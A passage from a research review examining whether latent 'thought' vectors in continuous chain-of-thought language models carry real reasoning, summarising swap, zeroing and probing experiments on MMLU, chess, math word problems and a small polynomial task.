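In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on logic problems, using five thoughts each. They then exchanged thoughts at random between multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The change in accuracy ranged from +0.9 to −3.4 percentage points, and 8% to 23% of answers changed. When they exchanged written reasoning instead, accuracy fell by 19 to 50 points and 53% to 75% of answers changed.

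They also tried to steer the models by shifting either the thoughts or the written reasoning along directions from a probe for harmful requests. Shifting the thoughts produced the intended change in at most 10% of cases, while shifting the written reasoning did so in 50% and 58% for two Llama models but only 12% for the other two. Their conclusion that thoughts are placeholders is too broad, because many MMLU questions require recall more than a series of steps, and the models learned to produce thoughts on a different task. Exchanging thoughts at random also provides no counterfactual target, so it can show that the thoughts don't matter much on these questions, but not what they contain.

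A chess experiment gave a similar result. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to explain a position and choose a move, with four thoughts replacing the first two sections of the explanation. The table shows how often the model chose a legal move in 100 positions, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded legal, strong moves.

| Content of the four thought positions | Before | After |
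|---|---:|---:|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector, averaged over other boards | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of similar length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The fixed vector contains no information about the current board, yet works as well as the real thoughts. A larger test of the final model, on 1,000 board positions, confirmed this and found that removing the thought positions reduced performance by a small but real amount. Kshirsagar concludes that training with thoughts mainly improves the model's weights. However, the model still writes three sections of explanation after the thoughts, and it may do the necessary computation there instead. It also picks the best move only 9% to 10% of the time, about as often as a random legal move would be best, so it may be doing little move selection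 that the thoughts could support.

Zeros contain no more information about the board than the fixed vector does, so the collapse in the zeros row happens because the model had never received such an input. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced one of six thoughts with zeros in Coconut and CODI models. This changed roughly 10% to 20% of answers to math word problems in several models, and mostly under 10% of answers to commonsense questions. Some of these answers could also have changed because the input was unfamiliar to the model.

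Li and colleagues also measured how zeroing one thought changed the answer the model would give from each later thought. In written reasoning, the largest effects were mostly on the next sentence or so, while in thoughts they were often further ahead, sometimes on the last thought. This is evidence against a simple chain in which each thought performs one step on the previous thought's result.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, draw the most favorable conclusion, that thoughts are faithful, compressed reasoning steps, but their results are less favorable. Removing every thought changed 10.7% of answers. Replacing all the thoughts with those from another question changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for written reasoning. They interpret this replacement as transferring a reasoning plan because 48.3% of the shifts were toward the other question's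 answer. If shifts toward and away from that answer are equally likely by chance, 48.3% is no evidence of transfer.

Their stronger result is that small edits to an early thought changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers. One of these edits follows the gradient that makes the correct answer more probable. Related edits raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points. As with the illusory directions in GPT-2, being able to control an output through a vector doesn't mean the model normally uses that vector to produce the output.

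These studies' conclusions differ more than their measurements. In all of them, a large model usually gives the same answer when researchers replace its thoughts with ones from another source.

### A small model with known intermediate values

The results are very different when a small model has to use its thoughts. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model with six thoughts on the polynomial task described earlier, modulo 50. In the two-hop version, the model needs the intermediate value $s_2$ to compute the answer, $s_3$.

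One test swapped the state at one position at a time between prompts that shared the last input, $x_3$, but had different values of $s_2$. A separate test blocked the answer position from attending to all but one of the thoughts and the markers around them. The table shows both results.

| Position | Answer becomes the source's after a swap | Accuracy when only this position is visible |
|---|---:|---:|
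| Marker before the thoughts | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |

With all these positions blocked, accuracy was 3.8%, so this model can't answer reliably without using its thoughts. The swaps at thoughts 5 and 6 probably failed because the answer position could still get the original value of $s_2$ from copies in earlier thoughts. Probes decoded $s_2$ from every thought with nearly perfect accuracy.

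The paired prompts share $x_3$, so the swap alone doesn't show whether the copied state contains $s_2$ or the finished answer. In another experiment, Liang and Pan changed $x_3$ and then restored some of the original states. Restoring the states at the thoughts never recovered the original answer, but restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer always did. The thoughts therefore contain $s_2$, and $x_3$ reaches the answer position directly.

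This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate value, but weaker evidence that each thought performs a step. The marker before the first thought already contains $s_2$, so the first hop is complete before the thoughts begin. The second hop happens at the answer position, after the last thought. The six thoughts in between mostly keep one value available.

The computation looks more sequential on three-hop questions. In most training runs, $s_2$ became readable early in the thoughts and $s_3$ near their end, although in some runs only $s_3$ became readable. With four or more hops, usually only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. The model can succeed without the earlier ones because, with a modulus of 50, 29 of the 49 possible multipliers map different running values to the same result. No multiplier does this when the modulus is prime, and accuracy fell sharply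 in that case. With a modulus of 41, even the last intermediate value was no longer readable.

Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task without arithmetic, where they could choose how many of the operations merged values. They also varied the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 on questions with 31 hops, and found that more thoughts did not reliably make the model work through more of the intermediate values.
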